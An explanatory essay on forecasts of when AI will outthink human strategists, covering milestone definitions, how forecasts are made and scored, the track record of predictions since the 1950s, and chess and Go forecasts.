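# When machines will outthink human strategists: the forecasts, what they rest on and how they have fared

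## What is being forecast and what a forecast can rest on

For more than seventy years, people have forecast when machines will think as well as humans do. Some of these forecasts bear on when machines will plan, bargain, bluff and compete better than people who do so for a living. At the end of 2026, the predicted dates are decades apart. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of forecasts, reports a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence from LEAP, a panel of specialists and superforecasters (people with a tested record of accurate forecasts, mostly on world politics). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives 2027 as the expected date for AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers. The dates differ partly because the groups disagree about how fast AI is improving,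 and partly because they are dating different events, neither of which is machines surpassing human strategists.

### What it takes to outthink a strategist

In a dock strike, a port operator might want smaller crews while the dockworkers' union wants to keep the crews it has. The city wants ships moving before an election, and a rival port would welcome a long stoppage. The union and the operator each have private information, such as how many weeks the strike fund will last or which customers are about to leave. If the operator gave way in the third week last time, the union will plan to hold out for three weeks. There is no fixed list of legal moves, so either side can leak a document, go to court, split the other's coalition or offer something nobody had thought to ask for. A settlement that looks clever when it is signed may prove ruinous when the contract runs out four years later,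 and by then too much else will have changed for anyone to say which decision did the damage.

Chess has only one of these features, an opponent who adapts. Poker adds hidden cards and often several players, but its rules are also fixed and each hand ends within minutes.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six abilities that would matter to an AI trying to gain power. One is strategizing, which covers planning, forecasting, setting priorities and analysis in pursuit of a distant goal. A reading group's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 8*, describes its use as "achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition", and Bostrom specifies that the opposition is intelligent. Both parts matter, since sending a probe to Saturn is a distant goal but involves no intelligent opponent. Bostrom lists persuasion and manipulation separately, under social skill,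 so the dock strike requires at least two of the six abilities.

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay on an online forum, starts instead from what chief executives, military officers and statesmen are good at. These skills include accurately modelling particular people and groups, building coalitions, delegating, and making plans that run for years and adapt as circumstances change. The essay treats strategic capacity as dependent on the situation as well as on skill, so an AI with no money, no allies and no way to act has little of it, however well it reasons.

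In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Weisiger (2025) argues that even the best possible strategist would win less often than the word "superhuman" suggests, because opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, which limits what intelligence can do. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, every strategy wins a third of the time against someone who picks each move at random with equal probability. Weisiger's historical case is the German attack on France in 1940, which worked but could have ended with the attacking army encircled if French and British generals had read the plan sooner. A machine might have found the best plan available, but that plan could still have failed.

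The ceiling applies only when the opponent is unpredictable, and people under pressure fall into habits that a good observer can exploit. So even if the argument is right, a machine could beat human strategists most of the time. But the argument also implies that a single win or loss would not show whether the machine or the human is the better strategist.

### Four events that need four dates

Forecasters and journalists often run together four things that could happen years apart.

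| Event | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Winning one game | A machine beats the best human players at a game with fixed rules |
| Strategic superiority | A machine beats skilled human opponents across many open-ended contests |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI matches or beats skilled people at nearly all mental work |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks |

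A win at one game is weak evidence about the other three events, and it can be weaker evidence than it seems of skill at the game itself. According to an article in Military Strategy Magazine, KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, lost to an amateur who built a large loop of stones while distracting the program in a corner of the board. The article takes the loss as a sign that such systems lack understanding. The loss shows at least that a program can play far above human level in ordinary games and still have a weakness, which an adversary will look for. Weisiger expects the first military AGI to have similar blind spots.

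AGI and strategic superiority are closer together, but neither guarantees the other. LEAP's definition of AGI, as Lee reports it, requires AI that surpasses the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. An AI could meet that standard while failing at the remaining 10% of tasks, which might well include hard bargaining. It could also out-negotiate everyone alive and still fall short of the standard, if it cost six times as much as a human negotiator. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* gives another reason an AI could be strategically superior without being AGI, which is that it can pay or persuade a person to do a task it is bad at.

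Superintelligence includes strategic superiority, more or less by definition. Anyone who gives superintelligence a 50% chance by some year should therefore give strategic superiority at least about 50% by the same year. A forecast of strategic superiority does not set a minimum probability for superintelligence in the same way.

Definitions of strategic ability also differ in how much they require. Bostrom reserves "superpower" for an ability that substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* requires an agent better than the best groups of humans. Strategic superiority, as defined in the table, requires only beating skilled human opponents, so it could come well before either. A commenter on the essay raised a difficulty for all such definitions. The human opponents will have AI helpers too, so the bar may rise as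 the machines improve. Forecasters should therefore specify whether the opponents have AI help, because beating a union negotiator is different from beating one who has a good AI adviser.

Forecasts often use three other milestones. Surveys of AI researchers ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour (FAOL), when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than workers do. The AI Futures Project's 2027 date is for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which arrives when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones. Getting from SAR to strategic superiority takes a further argument, so a date for SAR does not settle when strategic superiority will arrive. A system that improves AI at great speed would learn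 about people mostly from records, with little chance to deal with them live. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* raises the possibility that this would hold back the system's strategic skill, but finds that implausible.

Some forecasts name no event. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 list of predictions with "AGI 2027" and gave no definition. Lee asks how anyone will grade that a year later. The question is fair because the report grades its own earlier predictions and requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them.

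### Expert intuition

Forecasts of these events rest on one of three things: a specialist's overall judgement, a measured trend, or a model that combines the two.

Expert intuition is judgement given without a stated calculation. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when it deserves trust. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, and Klein had studied fire commanders and nurses whose snap decisions were remarkably good, but they found that they mostly agreed. They described skilled intuition as recognition. A nurse senses that an infant is falling ill because she has seen the signs before, even if she cannot name them.

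Recognition requires an environment regular enough to contain reliable signs of what is coming, and prolonged practice in it with quick, unambiguous feedback. When either is missing, people still have intuitions that feel just as convincing, so a forecaster's confidence is poor evidence that the forecast is right.

People who forecast the date of AGI get very little feedback, because AGI has never arrived before and will arrive only once, if at all. A researcher who makes a twenty-year forecast at forty finds out at sixty whether it was any good. The environment looks unpromising as well. Kahneman and Klein judged that long-term political forecasting offers effectively no reliable signs, citing Philip Tetlock's finding that experienced experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, checked AI dates against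 a longer list of features that help or hurt expert performance, and the only one they found that clearly favours the forecaster is that everybody expects some errors.

AI researchers know a great deal about AI, but knowing how to build a system is a different task from knowing when a much better one will exist. A researcher may have an excellent feel for whether this week's experiment will fail, because experiments fail often and quickly, and still have no skill at predicting when better systems will arrive. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern fractionated expertise. Professionals have real skill at some of their tasks and none at others, and they can't feel where the boundary lies.

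The conditions also apply to the skill being forecast. Kahneman and Klein count poker and warfare as regular but uncertain environments, where good moves reliably improve the odds without guaranteeing the result. A machine can practise poker millions of times, but it can practise the dock strike that often only against simulated unions, and the value of that practice depends largely on how closely they resemble real ones.

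### Trends, and models with guesses in them

A measured trend is a series of measurements that someone extends forward. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a very simple example. Leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing about 4.1-fold annually. Six years of such growth would bring revenue to nearly $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031.

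The forecast uses real measurements and sound arithmetic, but it also depends on two large judgements. The first is that revenue growth will continue, although every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. The second is that some level of revenue amounts to AGI, and nobody knows which level. The AI Futures Project itself points out both problems and gives the method only some weight.

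It prefers a trend in what AI can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. At that rate, an AI with a ten-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. If the horizon's doubling time stays constant, anyone can calculate when it will reach a month or a year. But someone still has to decide what horizon an AI needs before it can replace a company's programmers. METR's tasks are also largely software tasks, in which no opponent is trying to make the AI fail.

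Armstrong and Sotala had earlier warned that trends are a good guide to what they call grind, meaning progress that comes from steady work and money, but a poor guide to insight. A forecaster who extends a curve to AGI assumes that only grind remains, and should give reasons for that assumption.

A mixed model uses measurements where they exist and fills the gaps with judgement. In the AI Futures Project's model, some parameter values come from data and, the project says, "the rest are intuitive guesses". The model represents how computing power, human labour and AI's own contribution to research drive progress. Because many of the inputs are uncertain, the project runs the model many times with different values. Each run produces a date, and the spread of dates is the forecast. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, then adjusted the median by hand from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow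 for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

Using a model only partly escapes Kahneman and Klein's objection. They accept that formulas beat human judges when the signs are weak, because a formula applies the same weights every time. But they say this requires the right list of variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and little chance that changing circumstances will make the formula obsolete. AGI offers no body of similar cases, and AI that speeds up AI research is the kind of change that could make a formula obsolete. A model does let other people see the guesses it is built on and argue about them one at a time. The AI Futures Project's "best guess" is that extending trends has a better record than intuition alone, though one of its founders, Daniel Kokotajlo, reports that his own intuitions about AI have served him well for a decade. Such a record is the right kind of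 evidence for trusting someone's intuition, because it supplies some of the feedback that AGI itself cannot.

### How to read a date, and how to score it

A careful forecast spreads probability over many years, and a single date is only one point in that distribution. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates for 10% and 90%. Lifland's adjusted December 2025 forecast for the full automation of coding had a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. It therefore put a 40% chance on the five years before the median and another 40% on the more than 50 years between the median and 2085.

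In a lopsided spread like that, the mode, or single most likely year, can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 8% to 2030 and the rest to later years. The mode is 2027, even though the forecaster gives an 80% chance to later years, and the median is 2030, when the running total passes 50%. To clear up confusion between the two, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

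A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy should occur. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts, so whether AGI arrives in a given year cannot show that a forecaster is well calibrated.

Two rules score individual forecasts as penalties, so lower is better. The Brier score is (*p* − outcome)², where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave the event and the outcome is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The log score is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever did happen. Here are two forecasters who answer the question "Will it happen by the end of 2027?"

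| Forecast | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if it doesn't | Log, if it happens | Log, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

The bolder forecaster loses much more by being wrong than they gain by being right. Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so expects a Brier penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while saying 100% would raise the expected penalty to 0.30. The rules differ at the extremes. If an event fails to happen, forecasts of 99% and 99.99% receive almost the same Brier score, 0.98 and 1.00, while the log score doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. The log penalty is infinite if an event happens after a forecaster has called it impossible.

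Neither rule can score a forecast that an event will happen by 2050 until the event happens or 2050 arrives, but both can score the same forecaster's predictions about the next year once that year ends, if the questions were precise enough to have answers.

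## Dated predictions of machine intelligence from 1957 to 2012

Anyone can check the oldest dated predictions of machine intelligence, because their deadlines passed decades ago. The most quoted come from Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, and Marvin Minsky, who headed the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT. Simon allowed twenty years and Minsky a "generation", and both periods ended long before any machine could do what they had predicted. The boldest prediction, a machine of average human intelligence in the 1970s, was attributed to Minsky, but he denied making it.

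### Simon, Minsky and Good

Writers usually cite Simon (1965), in *The shape of automation for men and management*, for the claim that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked the original sources and dated the sentence to a 1960 essay, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. According to Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, the editors of a volume had asked Simon whether machines would manage the corporation of the future.

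Simon's answer depends on comparative advantage, the economic principle that each task should go to whoever is relatively better at it. He expected people to keep some service jobs in which "face-to-face human interaction is of the essence", and some problem solving that nobody had reduced to a routine. Much bargaining would fit one of these two categories. He did not expect mass unemployment either. In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Simon (1966) argued that economic institutions, not technology, determine how many people have work.

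Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have been predicting anything like HLMI. That is fair with respect to cost, since HLMI has to be cheaper than human workers and Simon required only that machines be capable. But comparative advantage doesn't weaken the technical claim. People can keep jobs that machines would do better, just as a manager who types faster than any secretary may still do well to hire one. Simon predicted what machines would be able to do, and they couldn't do it in 1980 or 1985.

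He had been vaguer in a 1957 talk, better known for its ten-year forecast about chess. There he said that "in a visible future" the range of problems machines could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied", a forecast that can't be scored because it has no date.

Minsky wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that people would have "substantially solved" the problem of creating artificial intelligence. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that deadline passed in the 1990s. Minsky had already changed his tone by 1982, when he called the problem "one of the hardest science has ever undertaken" (quoted in American Heritage, 2001).

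The 1970 prediction comes from a *Life* magazine article in which the journalist Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as promising, in three to eight years, a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would also play office politics, so this is one of the few early predictions to mention anything like strategic skill. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time and later told an interviewer that the quotation was "made up". Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that a robot could survey the moon for months, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

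Muehlhauser doesn't fully clear Minsky. Minsky remembered agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent machine might take "from four to four hundred years", but the earliest record of him endorsing that range is from 1981. Still, the quotation's history makes it poor evidence of what Minsky believed.

The mathematician I. J. Good stated the uncertainty in his forecasts, but his ranges were much too narrow. In 1959 he thought it more likely than not that a useful artificial brain would be built within a century. If so, he guessed, it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he named 1978, and by 1970 he had moved to 1994, give or take ten years.

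In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported an estimate from a study group looking at the US Air Force's future research problems. The group thought it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much "thinking or problem solving of military significance". Licklider expected people and computers to work as partners in the meantime. He put that period at 15 years, but added that it might be 10 or 500.

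None of these forecasters had a measured trend to extend. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) tried to reconstruct the reasons for the optimism from the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The organisers, who included Minsky and McCarthy, thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. Some of them had built computers or programming languages, and they were used to solving hard problems by starting from simple models. Computers already did calculations that only very able people could do, so parsing an English sentence, which any child can do, looked easy by comparison.

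Many early researchers also believed that a program good enough at chess would reveal the principles behind all intelligent behaviour. Both ideas were wrong, but Armstrong and colleagues judge that in 1955 the Dartmouth proposal would have looked like the most reliable estimate available.

### Dreyfus and the other doubters

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, compared AI research to alchemy in a report for the RAND Corporation. He had noticed that researchers would succeed with a simple version of a problem, make grand claims, run into unforeseen difficulties and end up disappointed. He explained this pattern by arguing that computers worked very differently from people, who use context and a great deal of unconscious processing to recognise objects and settle what an ambiguous sentence means, and that computers could not do the same.

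Dreyfus predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade, and it did by the mid-1970s. Muehlhauser had expected Dreyfus's report to be weak, but after reading it he thought its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

But Dreyfus went further, writing that the boundary of what computers could do "may be near", that nobody could do anything directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run people would have to think about "non-digital automata". He gave no date to check, but digital computers have since gone far past any boundary that was near in 1965. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues could already point to chess, passable translation and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Muehlhauser reads Dreyfus more charitably, suggesting that he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one that ran the programs of his day. This makes the claim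 easier to defend but narrower, since Dreyfus would have shown only that one approach would fail, and researchers were free to try others.

Other denials rested on logic. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube and the philosopher John Lucas both argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Armstrong and Sotala reply that the argument treats a working program as an idealised logical system, and that nobody has shown that people are free of the same limit. Even if the argument holds, it sets no limit on what a machine can achieve in practice, so no machine's performance could have disproved it.

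Of the doubters, Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and was one of the Dartmouth organisers, looks most accurate today. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might take a new kind of computer, in which groups of components performed each function together and no single component had a simple job. This is a fair description of a neural network, although he expected little from simulated nerve nets for a decade or two. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all, but he gave no year. At the 1961 panel where Shannon spoke, John Pierce of Bell Labs responded to Minsky's bets about what computers would eventually do by asking, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

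### Ninety-five dates and a misread column

Famous quotations are a poor sample of predictions because people remember the embarrassing ones. To get a better sample, Armstrong and Sotala used a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had assembled for the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI. Wang and Potter searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 included a date.

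The dates came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year for human-level AI. He took the midpoint of a range, the year with a 50% chance if a forecaster gave one, and the median expert's answer in a survey. If someone had predicted only partial AI, or only superintelligent AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged. He had to use his judgement for phrases such as "during this century".

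The predicted years varied widely, often by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala divided the predictions into 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) placed AI 16 to 25 years after they were made, as did 13 (39%) of the non-expert predictions. No other period of similar length was as popular. The two groups' predictions looked so similar that Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no more to offer on the question than non-experts.

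That conclusion rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether the forecaster was an expert, but did have one for how the forecaster had reached the date, with entries such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority" and 33 were not. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

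The label "expert" seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons and lay people who relied on experts. An AI researcher who argued from a model would therefore have counted as a "non-expert", while Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an "expert". The futurist Ray Kurzweil, Good and at least three others appeared in both groups because the database held several predictions from each. The 2014 paper repeated the comparison, so the correction applies there too.

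After Grace raised the problem, Armstrong sorted the forecasters again by who they were.

| Group | Dates 10 to 25 years ahead | Dates 75 years or more ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and one or two people could shift some of these figures a good deal. Even so, people who had chosen to work on AGI were about four times as likely as outsiders to expect it in 10 to 25 years. The same enthusiasm could have led them both to work on AGI and to expect it soon, so the difference doesn't show that they were better forecasters.

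The error does not affect how widely the predictions are scattered. Even without the dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years, and if two forecasters are fifty years apart, at least one of them is wrong by 25 years or more. Forecasters still tended to choose dates 10 to 25 years ahead, though this tendency was faint among ordinary AI researchers. The error also does not affect a test of the Maes-Garreau law, the idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 fell within five years of it.

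Another of their findings fails for a different reason. They compared 15 predictions whose dates had passed with the whole set, found the same pattern, and inferred that recent predictions were probably just as bad. *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, from AI Impacts, the forecasting research group for which Grace wrote, explains the problem. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30. By the end of 2010, without AI, all three of the 10-year predictions have failed, but only two of the 20-year ones and one of the 30-year ones. The 10-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of all the predictions. Failed predictions tend to have shorter horizons even when forecasters' habits never change, so if they match the full set, the habits must have changed.

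### Michie's poll and the people who publish dates

*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field of machine intelligence. Asked how long it would be before a computing system showed intelligence at adult human level, 27% answered 20 years or less, 32% between 20 and 50 years, and 42% more than 50. Michie, who ran a machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, wrote that such predictions lacked an objective basis and that all anyone could do was collect opinions.

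These opinions were fairly good. The 20-year mark passed in 1992 and the 50-year mark in 2022, so the most popular answer was also the most accurate.

The median is hard to determine. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, puts it at fifty years, but the poll seems to have offered nothing between 20 and 50, so anyone who expected 35 would have had to choose one or the other. Either way, most of these scientists expected a longer wait than Simon did. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* overstates the result by describing almost all of them as expecting more than twenty years, since about a quarter chose twenty or less.

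The published statements of the period look quite different. In a cleaned-up version of the database, six individual predictions date from before 1980, and all six put machine intelligence less than 30 years away, the median for the whole set. If early forecasters were as likely as later ones to fall below the median, the chance of all six doing so would be (½)⁶, or under 2%. Michie's poll had 63 answers to this question, from roughly ten times as many people, but Armstrong's coding rules reduce a survey to one date, so the whole poll counted no more than one of Good's guesses.

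A small difference in willingness to publish can make published predictions unrepresentative of what researchers believe. Take 1,000 researchers with the opinions in Michie's poll, so that 270 expect human-level AI within 20 years and 730 do not. Suppose one in ten of the first group publishes a date, and one in fifty of the second. A reader would then find 27 early dates and about 15 late ones, and conclude that nearly two-thirds of the field expects AI within 20 years, when the true figure is 27%. These rates are invented, but it is plausible that researchers who expect AI soon are more likely to publish a date. A scientist who thinks human-level AI is sixty years away has little reason to write an article about it, and Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no view on how long it would take.

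Optimism also affects who enters a field and whose forecasts a collector looks up. Of 65 individual forecasts in the later dataset, Muehlhauser traced 46 to three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and a single series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. One of those futurists had co-founded the institute that commissioned the collection. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) roughly estimates the bias from publication at less than a decade and the bias from asking groups selected for optimism at around two decades.

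Selection may explain only part of the gap. The scientists Michie surveyed answered in 1972, after 16 years in which AI had proved harder than the Dartmouth group hoped, while Simon and Minsky made their best-known predictions earlier. Good pushed his date back by 16 years between 1962 and 1970, so some people were changing their minds. But Shannon and Pierce had been doubtful from the start, and neither published a date that a collection of forecasts could include.

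### Always twenty years away

The predictions give some support to the joke that AI is always twenty years away. Many of the predicted dates fall 10 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and in the cleaned-up dataset the spread of waiting times is much the same for predictions made before and after 2000.

The twenty-year pattern fits the longer history less well. Michie's respondents mostly expected to wait longer than twenty years. Muehlhauser found only three individual predictions of anything like HLMI between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that captured a specialist's rules for one narrow task. At a 1984 panel, senior researchers warned that inflated hopes could bring on an "AI winter", and several reminded their colleagues of the failed promises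 of the 1960s.

A forecaster who did say "twenty years" every year could still be reasonable. Someone might believe that AI, if it hasn't arrived yet, has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance of getting through 20 years without it is then 0.966²⁰, or about 50%, so the median arrival date is 20 years away. Ten years later, if AI hasn't arrived and the belief is unchanged, the median is still 20 years away. AI Impacts makes the general point that some reasonable beliefs look the same after time has passed.

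But the belief ought to change, because anyone who had held it since 1956 would have given seventy years without human-level AI only a 9% chance. An outcome that unlikely suggests the yearly chance was lower, at least for most of the period.

### How far old failures count against a new forecast

AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so every forecast that dates it too early fails before it arrives. People would therefore see a string of missed dates whether AGI was a year away or a century away. Such a string is somewhat more likely if AGI is very hard to build, as the 9% figure suggests, but it cannot show that the next predicted date is wrong.

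The failures discredit the way Simon and Minsky reasoned. They had seen machines do a few impressive things and judged, from experience with easier problems, that the rest would follow. Anyone who reasons like that today should expect a similar result. A forecast from a measured trend has to be judged instead by whether the trend holds and whether the threshold it uses is meaningful.

In 1999 Kurzweil published a large set of predictions for 2009, based mainly on the trend of steady growth in computing power. Armstrong and colleagues broke them into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge them, allowing two extra years for the predictions to come true. The volunteers rated statements true or weakly true in about 42% of their judgements and false or weakly false in 46%, and couldn't classify the rest. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was impressive for specific claims about a decade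 ahead. Kurzweil himself counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct, which led them to trust his model more than his judgement.

But predicting what faster computers will do to everyday life is easier than dating AGI. Moravec and Waltz had real trend lines for computing power, but to get a date they still had to decide how much computing power was equal to a brain. The AI Futures Project has better trend lines, which track what AI systems can do, but it also has to choose a threshold.

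## Forecasts of when machines would beat people at strategy games

Games give forecasters a clearer threshold than AGI does. A program either beats the world champion or it doesn't, and the match has a date, whereas anyone forecasting AGI has to guess which threshold matters. Chess also has a rating scale that covers both people and programs, so forecasters could follow the programs' progress for years before the deciding match. Comparing programs with people is less clear-cut in Go, and even less so in Diplomacy and Stratego.

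### Chess took forty years instead of ten

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who were writing a chess program together, predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", provided that chess officials let it compete. AGIRecord's *simon-newell-1958*, an entry in an online collection of AI predictions, quotes the version printed in 1958, while Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* dates the forecast to 1957. Almost no programs could play a complete game at the time, so Simon and Newell had no record of progress to extend. Ten years later, the best programs still played well below master level.

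David Levy, an international master, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978. He won the bet, and the program Chess 4.7 took only one and a half points from him in their 1978 match. Levy also relied on intuition, but he knew from long practice what it takes to beat a master, and he was forecasting only ten years of progress towards his own level. He lost in December 1989, when Deep Thought, a machine in Pittsburgh, beat him 4–0 in London by telephone (Marsland and Schaeffer, 1990, *ComputerChess History*).

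Deep Thought's successor, IBM's Deep Blue, lost 4–2 to the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996. It beat him 3½–2½ in May 1997, forty years after the forecast that this would take ten years.

Even this date depends on the definition. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) points out that winning a match does not prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. On a Swedish list that rates programs by playing them against each other, the best program passed the best human rating only in 2006. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses the same list and puts the crossing at 2005. Match results fit the later dates. Vladimir Kramnik drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz in 2002 and Kasparov drew two matches against programs in 2003, but in 2005 the machine Hydra beat Michael Adams, a leading grandmaster, 5½–½. A forecast that a machine would beat the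 champion in a match would therefore have come true eight or nine years before a forecast that a machine would be stronger than any human.

### A straight line through the ratings

The Elo system rates players by their results. A player who is *x* points stronger than an opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10^(−*x*/400)) of the available points, which is about 76% for a lead of 200. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives the usual benchmarks as about 2200 for a master and 2500 for a grandmaster. Bobby Fischer's highest rating was 2785 and Kasparov's 2851.

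Moravec put a 1957 program at about 800, a beginner's rating. Programs first earned ratings above 2200 in the early 1980s. If that was in 1983, they had gained 1,400 points in 26 years, or about 54 a year. They needed another 585 to match Fischer's record, which would have taken 11 years at the same pace. Someone extrapolating from that pace in 1983 would have predicted a machine champion in about 1994, three years too early.

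AI Impacts could find no source for Moravec's starting rating of 800, but the forecast date doesn't depend much on it. Another chart shows a machine rated above 1000 in around 1950. A line starting there rises by only 36 points a year and reaches Fischer's record in 1999. A forecaster using Moravec's starting point in 1988 would have got 1995 from the program Hitech, which had just passed 2400, or 1992 from Deep Thought, which had reached 2552. All these dates fall within five years of Deep Blue's win.

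So the line was informative about 14 years ahead. It is hard to show that it was informative much earlier, because programs played so few rated games. Regan later compared Chess 4.7's moves against Levy with a modern program's choices and estimated that it had played at a rating of 2120, give or take 490, a range that runs from club player to strong grandmaster.

It is also easier to draw a straight line now that we know progress was roughly linear. Specialists in 1990 had better data than this and disagreed about how much deeper search would help. Ken Thompson of Bell Labs had tested his program Belle against versions of itself that looked further ahead, and found that each extra ply (a move by one side) added about 200 rating points. In a follow-up experiment, the gains shrank beyond seven plies. Hans Berliner, who built Hitech, ran similar experiments with his colleagues and concluded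 that deeper search without more chess knowledge "will not in any foreseeable time lead to World Championship level chess". The Deep Thought team projected that searching 14 or 15 plies, and further in critical lines, would bring a rating of 3400. Regan judges that Deep Blue's strength fell between the two projections.

Both groups extrapolated from measurements of what deeper search would add, and Berliner's conclusion assumed that chess knowledge would not improve. The history of ratings, by contrast, reflected every kind of improvement, so a forecaster who used it didn't need to know which kind would come next. Marsland and Schaeffer, surveying the field in the same year, thought it might "still take a few years to defeat Kasparov".

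Ray Kurzweil came closest, with a forecast that a computer would beat the world champion by 1998 (AGIRecord, *kurzweil-1990*). He later explained that programs had been gaining about 45 rating points a year while the best human rating hardly moved.

Chess programs improved steadily, partly because the number of move sequences they could examine grew steadily. Moravec (1998), in *Figure from ROBOT, Moravec, Oxford, 1998, Chapter 3*, credits a handful of good ideas and, above all, a ten-millionfold increase in that number. Progress remained steady after Deep Blue. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the Swedish ratings from 1984 to 2018 as a straight line and finds no jump equal to ten years of ordinary progress. The largest jump, in 2008, equalled about four years, and some of that came from testing programs on faster computers.

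### Go

Marsland and Schaeffer expected Go to replace chess as the test case for AI. Go has about 10¹⁰⁰ possible positions, compared with 10⁴³ for chess, and searching through moves, which had worked well in chess, seemed to help much less in Go. In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue's win, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go. He was judging from the difficulty of the game, without a trend to extrapolate.

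In 2014, Bostrom noted in *Superintelligence* that the Go program Zen had reached 6 dan in fast games by 2012, the level of a very strong amateur, and that programs had lately been improving by about one dan a year. Dan are Go ranks, and among amateurs each is worth roughly one stone of head start. If that pace continued, he wrote, programs might beat the world champion in about a decade. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the rival program Crazy Stone, gave *Wired* the same figure that year, though he said he disliked making predictions. Crazy Stone had just beaten a professional, but only with a head start of four stones.

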